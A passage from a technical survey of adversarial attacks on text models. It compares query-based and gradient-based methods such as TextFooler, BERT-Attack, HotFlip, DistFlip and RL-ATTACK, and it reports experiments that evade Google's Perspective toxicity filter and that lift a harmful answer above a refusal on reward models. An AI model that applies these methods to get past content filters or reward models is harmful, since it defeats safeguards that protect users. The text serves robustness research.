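For a 50-word sentence, ranking the words takes 50 queries. If each word has 40 candidates and the attack has to replace five words, testing them takes another $5 \times 40 = 200$, for a total of 250. More thorough searches of the same candidates cost far more:

| Search | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by deletion, then replace five words | $50 + 5 \times 40$ | 250 |
| Greedy: test every word's candidates before each of five replacements | $40 \times (50+49+48+47+46)$ | 9,600 |
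| Beam search of width 8, five replacements | $40 \times (50 + 8 \times 190)$ | 62,800 |
| Every combination of replacements | $41^{50} - 1$ | more than $10^{80}$ |

The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text for the first method, and with the square of the length for greedy and beam search. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this by measurement. Against BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to classification tasks, TextFooler used 60 queries on 8-word sentences, 1,134 on 215-word film reviews and 4,403 on 885-word news articles, or about five to eight queries per word. For long documents, an attacker can use fewer queries by ranking the sentences first and then ranking only the words in the most important one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) describes an attack called TextBugger as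 working this way.

The ranking seems to matter a great deal in one experiment and little in another. Jin and colleagues tested their attack on SNLI with the ranking and with words chosen at random. In SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 4.0% with the ranking and 59.2% without it. But when Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on SNLI with synonyms from the HowNet dictionary, the success rate was 84.8% with words ranked by the effect of deleting them and 82.6% with words in random order.

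The edit budget is the likely reason. Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words the same in the ranked and random versions, so the random version used up its edits on words that hardly affected the prediction. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text, so it eventually reached the important words in any order. The random order took fewer queries (30 against 47) because it skipped the ranking. On short texts, then, ranking mainly reduces the number of edits. On longer Yelp reviews with the same dictionary, it also raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%.

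### Getting candidates from a language model

A synonym list offers the same replacements for a word in every sentence, so it includes words that don't fit the context. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that takes its candidates from BERT, a masked language model, which has learned to fill in missing words from the words around them. The attacker runs a copy of BERT on their own computer, so generating candidates uses no queries to the target.

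The attack first ranks words by replacing each one with a mask token and measuring how much the target model's score for the correct label falls. It then runs its own BERT once on the unmasked text to get a list of likely words for every position. The original words stay visible in this step because masking them would let the candidates drift further from the original meaning. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" would fit just as well. For words that consist of several tokens, the attack combines candidate tokens and keeps the combinations that the language model scores as most plausible. Like TextFooler, it then tests the candidates for one important word after another.

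On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% with an average of 273 queries per review, while TextFooler cut it to 6.6% with 743. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words, 4.1% compared with TextFooler's 12.8%. The target was also an adapted BERT, which might have made the candidate words unusually effective. But the attack also worked on an older type of network that shares nothing with BERT, cutting its accuracy on film reviews from 89.8% to 10.2%.

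A masked language model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms from its suggestions. In one of their examples from an inference data set, the attack changed the meaning of a sentence by replacing "Some rooms have balconies" with "Many rooms have balconies". Human judges labelled the original texts from that data set with 90% accuracy and the altered versions with 70%. On film reviews, their accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%. Part of the attack's success on inference therefore comes from texts whose correct label is no longer clear.

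### Why a short list can replace much of the gradient

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 50-word sentence has about 1.5 million single-word replacements. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to rank them all after two passes through the model, but no black-box attacker could test that many. However, replacements must preserve the sentence's meaning, which rules out nearly all of them. To make up for the missing gradient, a black-box attacker uses a dictionary or language model to find acceptable replacements, and 50 queries to rank the sentence's words by how sensitive the classifier is to each. If each word has 40 acceptable replacements, 2,000 remain, and the attacker needs to test only 200 of them to replace five words.

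Five rounds of greedy gradient search take five forward and five backward passes, or about as much computing as 15 queries. A careful white-box attacker might also test the ten best-ranked candidates in each round, which raises the total to about 65. The black-box attack in the example needs 250 queries, only about four times as many.

Yoo and colleagues compared deletion with gradients for ranking words, keeping the rest of the attack the same. Their gradient version ranked each word by the size of the loss gradient at that word. Deleting words or replacing them with an "unknown" symbol worked as well as the gradient or better in 12 of 15 settings, but the gradient needed fewer queries. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, it used 94 queries on average and deletion used 238, with almost equal success rates. The gradient ranking therefore did better at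 very small query budgets. The comparison tested gradients only for ranking words, whereas HotFlip also uses them to estimate the effect of each replacement.

A short list of candidate edits helps only if it contains damaging ones. A black-box attacker can look up words close to "good" in a dictionary, but has no similar resource for finding which typo in "good" will mislead a character-level classifier. The attacker can still find the important words by deletion but then has to guess which characters to change, so a gradient would probably help more with typos than with synonyms.

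### Genetic and random search

Working through the words one at a time is a greedy search, so a poor early choice stays in the text. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the more successful ones. Their attack also needs the model's probabilities, and works as follows:

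1. Make 60 altered copies of the text. For each, pick a word at random, find its eight nearest neighbours in a synonym space, keep the four that a language model thinks fit best, and use the one that most raises the target label's probability.
2. Query the model with all 60 texts, and stop if one of them gets the wrong label the attacker wants.
3. Otherwise, draw pairs of "parents", favouring texts with a higher probability for that label. Make a "child" from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other.
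4. Change one more word in each child as in the first step, and repeat for up to 20 generations.

Choosing among four candidates for 60 texts takes up to 240 queries per generation, or about 4,800 over 20 generations. The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and 70% of SNLI pairs. A simpler version that repeatedly applied the first step to a single text succeeded on 52% of the reviews. But the simpler version picks its words at random, so the difference doesn't show that using a population works better than a greedy search that chooses its words well.

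Yoo and colleagues tested this by giving every search method the same candidates and the same rules. Their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with WordNet synonyms and no limit on queries, were:

| Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy over all words | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
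| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Particle swarm, the method of Zang and colleagues, also keeps 60 texts, but each one takes words from its own best earlier version and from the best text in the population. It had the highest success rate here, but used about 120 times as many queries as ranking words by deletion. The genetic algorithm did worse than plain greedy search while using more than five times as many queries. It beat a beam search of width 8 in only one of the 15 settings, although it used more queries in 11 of them.

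Random search keeps one text instead of a population. It tries a random allowed edit and keeps it if it lowers the probability of the correct label. The method in the first row of the table is similar, but although it visits the words in random order, it picks the best synonym for each. It came within half a percentage point of the deletion ranking with half as many queries, so much of the strength of synonym attacks comes from having good candidates and checking them.

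All these searches need probabilities to tell whether an edit has helped. If the model returns only a label, most single edits produce no visible change. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore starts from a text that already fools the model. To create this text, it puts random synonyms at up to 30% of positions until the label changes. It then restores original words one by one for as long as the label stays wrong, guided by how similar each restoration makes the text to the original, and finally runs a genetic search. The attacker can compute similarity without the target model, so it needs only the target's label to check whether each version still fools it.

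### Using gradients from another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate, their own substitute for the target model. They can build examples without querying the target and need only one query to test each. But an edit may fail on the target if it exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

How well adversarial examples transfer between text classifiers varies a lot with the task. Jin and colleagues took TextFooler examples that fooled one model and tested them on two others. The other models still classified 75% to 90% of the film reviews correctly, but only 49% to 68% of the examples from SNLI, an inference dataset. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with BERT-Attack, where accuracy was 71% to 87% on film reviews and 43% to 60% on inference. Both teams made their examples with black-box attacks, and examples made with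 gradients could transfer better or worse.

Another way to use a surrogate is to train a network on the edits that a white-box attack chooses. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) did this for classifiers that detect toxic comments. They trained a surrogate on a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments, then ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in its training set until the surrogate's toxicity probability fell below 15%. Each flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the chosen position and character as the answer. A second network trained on these examples (roughly 46,000 to 64,000, depending on the version of HotFlip) learned to predict the next flip from the text alone.

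The resulting attacker, DistFlip, computes no gradients and does no search. It picks each flip in 12 milliseconds on a 2017 graphics card. The best version learned from a slower form of HotFlip that uses gradients to shortlist flips and then tests them on the surrogate. Attacking the surrogate, it compared with other methods as follows:

| Attack | Average flips needed | Time per attack, relative to DistFlip |
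|---|---|---|
| DistFlip, best version | 5.05 | 1 |
| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip with exact tests | 3.2 | 108 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | not reported |

DistFlip was 19 to 39 times faster than ordinary HotFlip and needed only slightly more flips. The speed figures exclude the time spent running HotFlip on thousands of comments and training the network, so the method saves time only for someone who wants many adversarial examples. The comparison with random flips also overstates DistFlip's advantage, because the random attack did not test its flips and discard the useless ones, as Key\* can.

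Gil and colleagues then used DistFlip on 136 toxic comments and submitted the results to Google's Perspective API, a deployed toxicity classifier whose parameters they could not see. They had stopped editing each comment once their own surrogate gave it a toxicity probability below 50%. An average of five flips per comment lowered Perspective's average score from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments were no longer classified as toxic. That 42% includes comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, which the researchers label "uncertain". In a separate test, human annotators judged 87.6% of attacked comments toxic, nearly the same as the 89.8% for unaltered ones.

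Some of the flips HotFlip finds on one model therefore also fool another, and a network can learn to produce them. The experiment doesn't show how much imitating HotFlip contributed to the attack's success, because Gil and colleagues did not report how often random flips or examples taken directly from HotFlip fooled Perspective.

### Learning from the target's scores

DistFlip learns from gradients on a surrogate, but an attacker network can also learn from the target's scores. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with the two steps of BERT-Attack.

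Their attacker is a BERT model in which only 0.6 million of 109.5 million parameters can change. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions and queries the target with the result. The reward $r$ is the fall in the target's probability for the correct label. The update follows

$$\nabla R \approx \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} r(x_i^*, x_i)\,\nabla \log A(x_i^* \mid x_i)$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $b$ is the number of texts in a batch, $x_i^*$ is the altered version of text $x_i$, and $A$ is the probability with which the attacker produces that version. The gradient on the right runs only through the attacker's own network. The target contributes just a number, $r$, so the method stays black-box, but over many queries the attacker learns which tokens tend to mislead this particular target. At attack time, it ranks the tokens by deletion, takes the three most important ones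 and tests up to 40 learned candidates for each.

Chen and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for SNLI and for MNLI, which is similar but has more varied text and two test sets. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. "Untrained" means the same attacker before reinforcement learning.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
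|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| Untrained | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| BERT-Attack | 5.73% (16) | 7.90% (19) | 7.00% (24) |
| TextFooler | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.30% (86) |

Attacks that use only the final label left 1.3% on SNLI, which is lower still, but with 1,000 queries and more changed words.

Training explains only a small part of how RL-ATTACK cuts accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries, a striking result for an attack without gradients. The untrained attacker leaves accuracy at 2% to 6%, and on MNLI it beats TextFooler by more than six percentage points, probably because its rules are looser. TextFooler has to find a synonym with the right part of speech, while RL-ATTACK has no grammar rule and in one example replaces a full stop with the letter "g". The reward can include a term for similarity of meaning, but the reported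 attacks on these data sets set its weight to zero. In SNLI, the attacked second sentences are also only about eight words long, so ranking their words takes few queries.

The query counts exclude queries made during training, which Chen and colleagues consider minor because they train against cheap models that they run themselves. Those queries would matter more to an attacker who has to pay for each one or whose target limits them. The TextFooler figures are identical to those Jin and colleagues published in 2019, which suggests that the two attacks were not tested on the same copy of BERT. For BERT-Attack on SNLI, Li and colleagues had reported 7.4%, not 5.73%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of settings, their modest test sets and the lack of a grammar rule. They also tried the method on three chat models, where training again helped, though in some cases very little.

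## How large the gap is in classifiers, translation models and text scorers

The 2018 evidence that white-box attacks on text are much stronger than black-box attacks came from experiments in which the black-box attacks edited characters at random. Later studies compared gradient attacks with black-box methods that select their edits carefully, such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack. In these studies the white-box advantage is usually smaller, and in some tests the black-box attack is stronger.

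### HotFlip against random flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran HotFlip on a tenth of the AG's News test set, or about 760 news items. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier chose a wrong class with at least a required confidence. When they required a confidence of 0.9, HotFlip with beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items. When they required 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character item, under a limit of 10%. On the full test set, with flips only and no required confidence, the success rate was 98.16%.

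The black-box attack was Key\*, which queries the classifier with random character changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues plot its success rate against the required confidence and describe the white-box attack as "much more damaging". They don't state how many random changes Key\* could test before choosing one, and its strength depends heavily on that number. In a 200-character text, the best flip it found would rank about 271st on average among all possible flips with 50 tests per edit, and about 14th with 1,000.

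Key\* used greedy search, and HotFlip did worse with greedy search than with beam search. Part of the gap between HotFlip's best results and Key\*'s therefore comes from beam search, which a black-box attacker could also use.

In Gil and colleagues' toxic-comment experiments, a random attacker that never tested any flips needed about 12 times as many flips as HotFlip. This gives a rough upper limit for the gap in this kind of task.

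The gradient helps an attacker little when the rules allow few edits, as HotFlip's word-level test shows. HotFlip attacked a small network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It had full access to the model, but its edits had to follow rules for preserving meaning, including a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the old and new words' embeddings. Under these rules, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, changing "good" to "terrific" in a scathing review misled the classifier.

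Black-box synonym attacks often reach success rates of over 80%, but they usually change more words under looser rules, so comparing them with this 2% doesn't show that gradients are useless for words. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules, its success rate fell below 20%.

### In translation, the gap depends on the goal

Ebrahimi and colleagues began their translation study with attacks meant only to ruin the output. The white-box and black-box attackers each made one edit in every word, but the white-box attacker chose each edit by its gradient estimate, while the black-box attacker chose at random. The table shows the BLEU scores of translations into English after each attack, with the white-box score first. A lower score means more damage.

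| Edit | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

On clean text, the French system scored about 37.5, the German one 31.8 and the Czech one 26.4, so every attack in the table destroyed most of the translation quality. The gradient's largest advantage over random choice was 2.71 points, for French flips. For German and Czech swaps, random choice did slightly more damage.

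Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of possible edits. A five-letter word allows only four swaps of neighbouring letters, so a random swap is often a good one. With an alphabet of 70 characters, the same word allows 345 flips, and a random flip is less likely to be among the best. Insertions don't fit this explanation well. They also require the attacker to choose a new character, yet the French gap was only 0.11 points. The gradient's estimate for an insertion adds up a chain of flips, so it may be less accurate.

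The researchers also tested a mix of the four edits, in the proportions found in real spelling mistakes, on systems that keep four partial translations. Random edits lowered the French score to 6.85, and gradient-chosen edits lowered it to 5.36. The gaps for German and Czech were similar, at 1.28 and 1.37 points.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that an untargeted attack is the wrong test for a system this brittle. That is reasonable, because when scores are already near zero, a better attack can't lower them noticeably further. A test with only one or two edits per sentence might have separated the attackers better, but the study doesn't include one. Its results do show that an attacker who can put a typo in every word and only wants a bad translation gains very little from gradients.

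The gap was much larger when the attacker had to remove one chosen word from the translation and leave the rest alone. To measure this, the researchers compared the attacked translation $T_{adv}$ with the original translation $T$ and with a perfect result $T_p$, in which only the chosen word is missing. An attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

A high $\alpha$ excludes attacks that remove the word by turning the whole sentence into gibberish. In one German example, the attack removed a swear word but also disturbed much of the sentence, for a ratio of 0.52. It would count as a success with $\alpha = 0.5$ but not with $\alpha = 0.6$. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the white-box attack was significantly more successful than the random one on this measure. It also needed fewer edits and queries:

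| Source language | Edits, white-box | Edits, random | Queries, white-box | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts are averages over the attacks that removed the word, whether or not the rest of the translation stayed intact. The query counts are almost certainly totals for a whole test set of about 1,100 sentences, because a greedy gradient attack runs the model about once per edit. It could edit at most 20% of the characters here, so it could not have made 2,300 queries on an ordinary sentence. The French totals come to about two queries per sentence for the white-box attack and eight for the random one.

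The random attacker was also a weak opponent. It made only about one query per edit, so it can't have compared many alternatives or undone many useless edits. A better black-box attacker could delete each source word in turn to find the one that the chosen output word depends on, then test random typos in that word. The first step takes 20 queries for a 20-word sentence. This attacker would use far more queries than the white-box attack but might need no more edits. The white-box advantage in edits has therefore been shown only against an attacker who doesn't look for the right word. The white-box and random attacks also took about equally long to run.

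Replacing a word in a translation with a specific other word is harder still, because a translation system has tens of thousands of wrong words, most of them very unlikely in any given sentence, whereas a news classifier has only three wrong classes. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore made the task easier by targeting the word that the system ranked second most likely at that point. The white-box attack also used a beam search of width 5. Its success rate was much lower than for removing a word, but still significantly higher than that of the black-box attack. When the target was the 100th most likely word, the success rate fell by a factor of more than ten.

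In one success, the attack changed "feminist" to "ruin" with two edits and left the rest of the translation intact. In another, it changed "competition" to "throwaway", the 100th most likely word, but had to make the source word unrecognizable.

The gap probably depends on the attacker's goal because some goals can be reached by many more edits than others. Nearly any typo harms a fragile translation system a little, so an attacker who chooses edits at random wastes few of them. Far fewer typos remove a particular word, and fewer still replace it with another particular word, so ranking edits by gradient helps more with these goals. The study supports this for attackers who choose edits at random, but it doesn't show how well a black-box attacker with a good search method would do on the harder goals.

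### Gradient attacks against TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Between 2021 and 2024, several studies compared gradient attacks with stronger black-box attacks. Their main targets were BERT and similar classifiers, which are small by current standards, so the results below are best read as evidence about older models.

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA, their attack that optimises a probability for every token, with the target model's own gradients. They also tested a transfer version, in which they optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, an early language model, and then tried texts sampled from those probabilities on BERT. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. Each example in MNLI, the inference data set, pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may follow from it, and the attack changes only one of the two.

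| Data set | No attack | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, transfer | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.1 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.0 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 84.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| MNLI, premise | 84.6 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 25.3 |

The white-box attack, GBDA, beat both black-box attacks on every data set, though its lead over BERT-Attack varied from 0.6 to 9.6 percentage points. All the attacks misled the classifier on most texts. GBDA's texts also stayed closer to the originals, as measured by a separate similarity model, scoring 0.80 on AG's News compared with 0.63 for BERT-Attack.

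On Yelp and MNLI, the transfer version lowered BERT's accuracy more than the white-box version did, even though it saw only BERT's final labels and not its gradients. Two likely reasons are that it could try up to 1,000 texts on BERT, while the white-box version stopped after 100, and that its texts were less similar to the originals.

The black-box results may come from a different copy of BERT. The Yelp figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler, including the query counts, exactly match those Li and colleagues had published for a classifier whose clean accuracy was 95.6%, not 97.3%, so a gap of less than a percentage point, as on Yelp, means little.

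Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, came closer to isolating what the gradient contributes. Their attack, T-PGD, adds a small continuous perturbation to the word embeddings of a BERT model that the attacker has trained. It repeatedly moves the perturbation a short step along the gradient and uses the output layer of a masked language model to turn the perturbed internal states back into words. Once the accumulated steps change the words, the attacker may try the new text on the target.

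The target returns only a label, so this is formally a black-box attack. But when the target is also a BERT model trained on the same data, the attacker's gradients are probably close to the target's. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, T-PGD succeeded against BERT on 97.0% of the texts, compared with 90.4% for BERT-Attack and 85.4% for TextFooler. Against XLNet, a different pretrained model, T-PGD and BERT-Attack both succeeded on 97.3%.

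Yuan and colleagues then replaced the gradient with random noise of the same mean and variance and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Success against BERT fell from 97.0% to 47.5%, and against the three other models it fell by 38 to 47 percentage points. T-PGD therefore depends heavily on the gradient's direction. But BERT-Attack, which searches using the target's scores and no gradients, reached 90.4% on the same task, so the random version of T-PGD is a poor guide to what black-box attacks can do.

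T-PGD also needed more queries than the other attacks. Against XLNet on SST-2, it used 211 on average, compared with 67 for BERT-Attack and 97 for TextFooler. When the researchers limited its steps so that it used about 90 queries, its success rate dropped to 89.3%, below BERT-Attack's. However, it changed only 14.8% of the text, compared with 23.8% for BERT-Attack, and it didn't need the target model's scores.

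Both attacks' success rates are too high because they include texts whose meaning changed. Yuan and colleagues asked three people to label original and attacked SST-2 sentences as positive or negative. The judges agreed with the correct label for 92% of the originals, 68% of T-PGD's texts and 48% of BERT-Attack's, where guessing would give about 50%. Many of the successes counted for BERT-Attack were probably sentences whose sentiment had changed or become unclear. T-PGD's advantage may therefore be larger than the gap in success rates, though the judges saw only 100 texts from each attack.

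### When query-only attacks come out ahead

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests TextGrad, a gradient attack that Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a more efficient relative of GBDA. On AG's News with a BERT classifier, TextGrad succeeded on 85.9% of the texts and TextFooler on 79.0%. With RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, TextFooler did better, succeeding on 84.5% against TextGrad's 78.8%.

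The most successful attack in the comparison on both models uses no gradients. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed it themselves and call it Charmer. It edits characters instead of words and works as follows:

1. Put a space at each possible position in the text, including between characters, and measure how much the loss rises.
2. Take the positions with the largest rises and try every character of the alphabet there.
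3. Keep the altered text with the highest loss.
4. Repeat until the classifier gets the text wrong.

Charmer applies TextFooler's ranking idea to characters. It succeeded on 98.5% of the AG's News texts against BERT and 96.9% against RoBERTa, with fewer than four character edits on average. The first step takes $2 \times 200 + 1 = 401$ queries for a 200-character text, and the attack repeats it after every edit, so a typical successful attack takes well over a thousand queries. Even so, Charmer took 8.7 seconds per text on BERT, about the same as TextGrad's 8.0. A faster version succeeded on 95.9% of the texts and took 3.1 seconds per text.

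Charmer and TextGrad make different edits, so Charmer's lead doesn't prove that queries are better than gradients. TextGrad replaces whole tokens, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite its original evaluation, in which 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning. Charmer can add a stray letter or space that a reader would ignore. A gradient attack with the same freedom might do as well with fewer queries. But an attacker who can make enough queries evidently doesn't need gradients to break these classifiers with very few edits, even at the character level, where HotFlip seemed to have its greatest advantage.

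The same attack can also have very different success rates in different studies. The next table shows these rates on AG's News with BERT in the three comparisons. The figures for Guo and colleagues are calculated from the accuracies above.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 96% (white-box), 91% (transfer) | 78% (transfer) | 42% |
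| BERT-Attack | 89% | 81% | 30% |
| TextFooler | 87% | 89% | 79% |

BERT-Attack's success rate varies by 59 percentage points between studies, while its gap to white-box GBDA in the first column is only seven points. Different rules for acceptable edits are a likely cause of the variation. In the 2024 comparison, for example, the texts from GBDA and BERT-Attack both had a similarity of 0.93 to the originals, while TextFooler's had 0.84. GBDA was weak on one data set in that comparison but succeeded on 98% of the texts in another. With this much variation, small differences between gradient and black-box attacks aren't enough to determine which is stronger. That would require a test that uses the same search and the same edit rules for both.

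### The same search for every attack

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* comes close to such a test. Its targets are retrievers, rerankers and reward models, which all give a text a single score. Retrievers find passages that match a search query, and rerankers improve the order of those passages by reading each one together with the query. Reward models score a chatbot's answers, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot.

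For retrievers and rerankers, the researchers took three irrelevant passages per query and edited each one until it ranked first. The retriever ranked it against 8.8 million other passages and the reranker against 100. For reward models, they took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three rejected ones, and edited the rejected answers until they outscored the good one. They used only prompts on which every reward model ranked the good answer first before the attack.

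Three attacks used the same beam search but got their candidate edits in different ways:

- **Random edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **HotFlip** uses the gradient to propose token replacements.
- **Masked-model edits** replace words or tokens with suggestions from ModernBERT-large, a masked language model, and use no gradients.

Each step starts from 16 partly edited texts and makes 16 candidates from each, or 256 in total. The attack runs the target on all of them and keeps the 16 best, up to eight of which may come from the previous step. It stops when it succeeds or after 512 steps, so every attack can test up to 131,072 candidates. HotFlip also needs gradients for up to 16 texts per step, which increases the computation spent on the target by somewhat more than a tenth. The black-box attacks are much stronger here than those of 2018 because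 they compare 256 exact scores before every decision.

The table shows the average number of steps on models without adversarial training, with the success rate in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Target | HotFlip | Random edits | Masked-model edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT-base) | 16 (100%) | 63 (99.7%) | 34 (100%) |
| Reranker (Qwen3-0.6B) | 62 (97.9%) | 122 (94.2%) | 88 (93.8%) |
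| Reward model (Llama-3.2-3B) | 94 (95.3%) | 98 (93.3%) | 49 (99.3%) |

Nearly every attack eventually succeeds, so the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. On the retriever, HotFlip needed about a quarter as many steps as random edits and half as many as masked-model edits. Its advantage was smaller on the reranker. On the reward model, HotFlip was barely ahead of random edits, while masked-model edits needed about half as many steps as HotFlip and succeeded more often.

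HotFlip's small lead over random edits on the reward model comes entirely from failing less often. Excluding the failed attacks and their 512 steps, random attacks needed about 68 steps on average and HotFlip attacks about 73. These averages cover slightly different sets of answers, so the difference isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that gradients made the successful attacks shorter.

The researchers repeated the test on three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The company Skywork had trained these on 26 million pairs of answers and, as far as the researchers know, without adversarial training. Masked-model edits again needed the fewest steps at every size:

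| Model size | HotFlip | Random edits | Masked-model edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 230 (86.3%) | 198 (86.0%) | 111 (95.0%) |
| 3 billion parameters | 308 (68.3%) | 347 (57.3%) | 180 (89.7%) |
| 8 billion parameters | 166 (88.0%) | 215 (84.0%) | 118 (93.7%) |

HotFlip's advantage falls from the retriever to the reranker to the first reward model as the models get larger, but something about reward models, or about the texts they score, seems to matter more than the number of parameters. In the Skywork results, the advantage didn't fall with size: HotFlip needed more steps than random edits on the smallest model and fewer on the two larger ones.

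One possible reason is that the masked model's suggestions fit the context. A reward model is trained to score well-written answers higher, so a string of strange tokens may lower the score even while it exploits a weakness. Masked-model edits can also improve an answer. In one example from the paper, the rejected answer gives instructions for producing racist content. After 195 masked-model edits, it outscores a polite refusal, but the edits have also added remarks that such content is illegal and should not be allowed. The answer is still far worse than a refusal, but some of the increase in its score may be deserved. The experiment counts any reversal of the ranking as a success, so it doesn't show how much of the black-box lead comes from edits like these.

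The three attacks also take steps of different sizes. HotFlip and the masked-model attack replace a whole token or word, while a random edit may change only one character. Comparing step counts is therefore somewhat unfair to random edits, and the comparison between HotFlip and masked-model edits is cleaner. In the same example, HotFlip needed 371 steps, while random edits needed 4,295, far beyond the limit in the main experiment.

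The measured strength of a black-box attack also depends on its budget. Random edits succeeded against the untrained retriever in 99.7% of cases with the full budget, but in 72.2% when limited to 8,192 candidates, a sixteenth as many. The smaller budget allowed eight texts per step, eight candidates for each text, and at most 128 steps.

### How much of the gap the gradient explains

The retriever and reranker results show roughly how much of the gap is due to gradients. On the retriever, HotFlip takes about 47 fewer steps than random edits. Masked-model edits, which need no gradients, save 29 steps, or about 62% as many. On the reranker, HotFlip saves 60 steps and masked-model edits save 34, or about 57% as many. By this measure, somewhat more than half of HotFlip's advantage over random edits disappears when the black-box attacker has better candidate edits. The remaining gap, a factor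 of 2.1 on the retriever and 1.4 on the reranker, is a fair estimate of what gradients add when both attackers search equally hard. On the reward models, the masked-model attack is faster than HotFlip, so no advantage can be attributed to gradients.

For word replacements in classifiers, the white-box attack beat BERT-Attack by at most about ten percentage points in Guo and colleagues' experiments, and part of that lead could come from different copies of BERT or different rules. Gradients helped produce texts closer to the originals, both in those experiments and in T-PGD. White-box access may therefore improve the quality of adversarial examples more than it increases their number.

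The division is least certain for the 2018 results that show the largest gaps. Random typos ruined translations nearly as well as typos chosen with gradients, so there was little advantage to explain. To remove a chosen word from a translation, the random attacker needed three to four times as many edits. Gradients probably explain more of that gap, since useful typos are rare and no dictionary lists them. But neither 2018 paper tested a black-box attacker that first located the important words and then compared many typos, as Charmer later did on classifiers, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain against such an attacker.

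## Why gradients help less against large language models

In small retrievers and rerankers, gradients cut the number of search steps by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 compared with the best gradient-free attack. In larger language models, this advantage often shrinks or disappears when both attackers use the same amount of compute. The gradient is still exact at the text where the attacker computes it, but in larger models it is worse at predicting the effect of replacing one token with another.

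### Long steps on a curved surface

An attacker on a language model usually wants to lower a loss, to make some chosen output more probable. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ moves the embedding by the step $v = e_b - e_a$, and the gradient $g$ predicts that the loss will fall by

$$-g \cdot v = \|g\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A token can therefore score well because its step points the right way or because its step is long. As *TAO-Attack* (2026) illustrates, a distant token can outrank one that matches the gradient's direction better.

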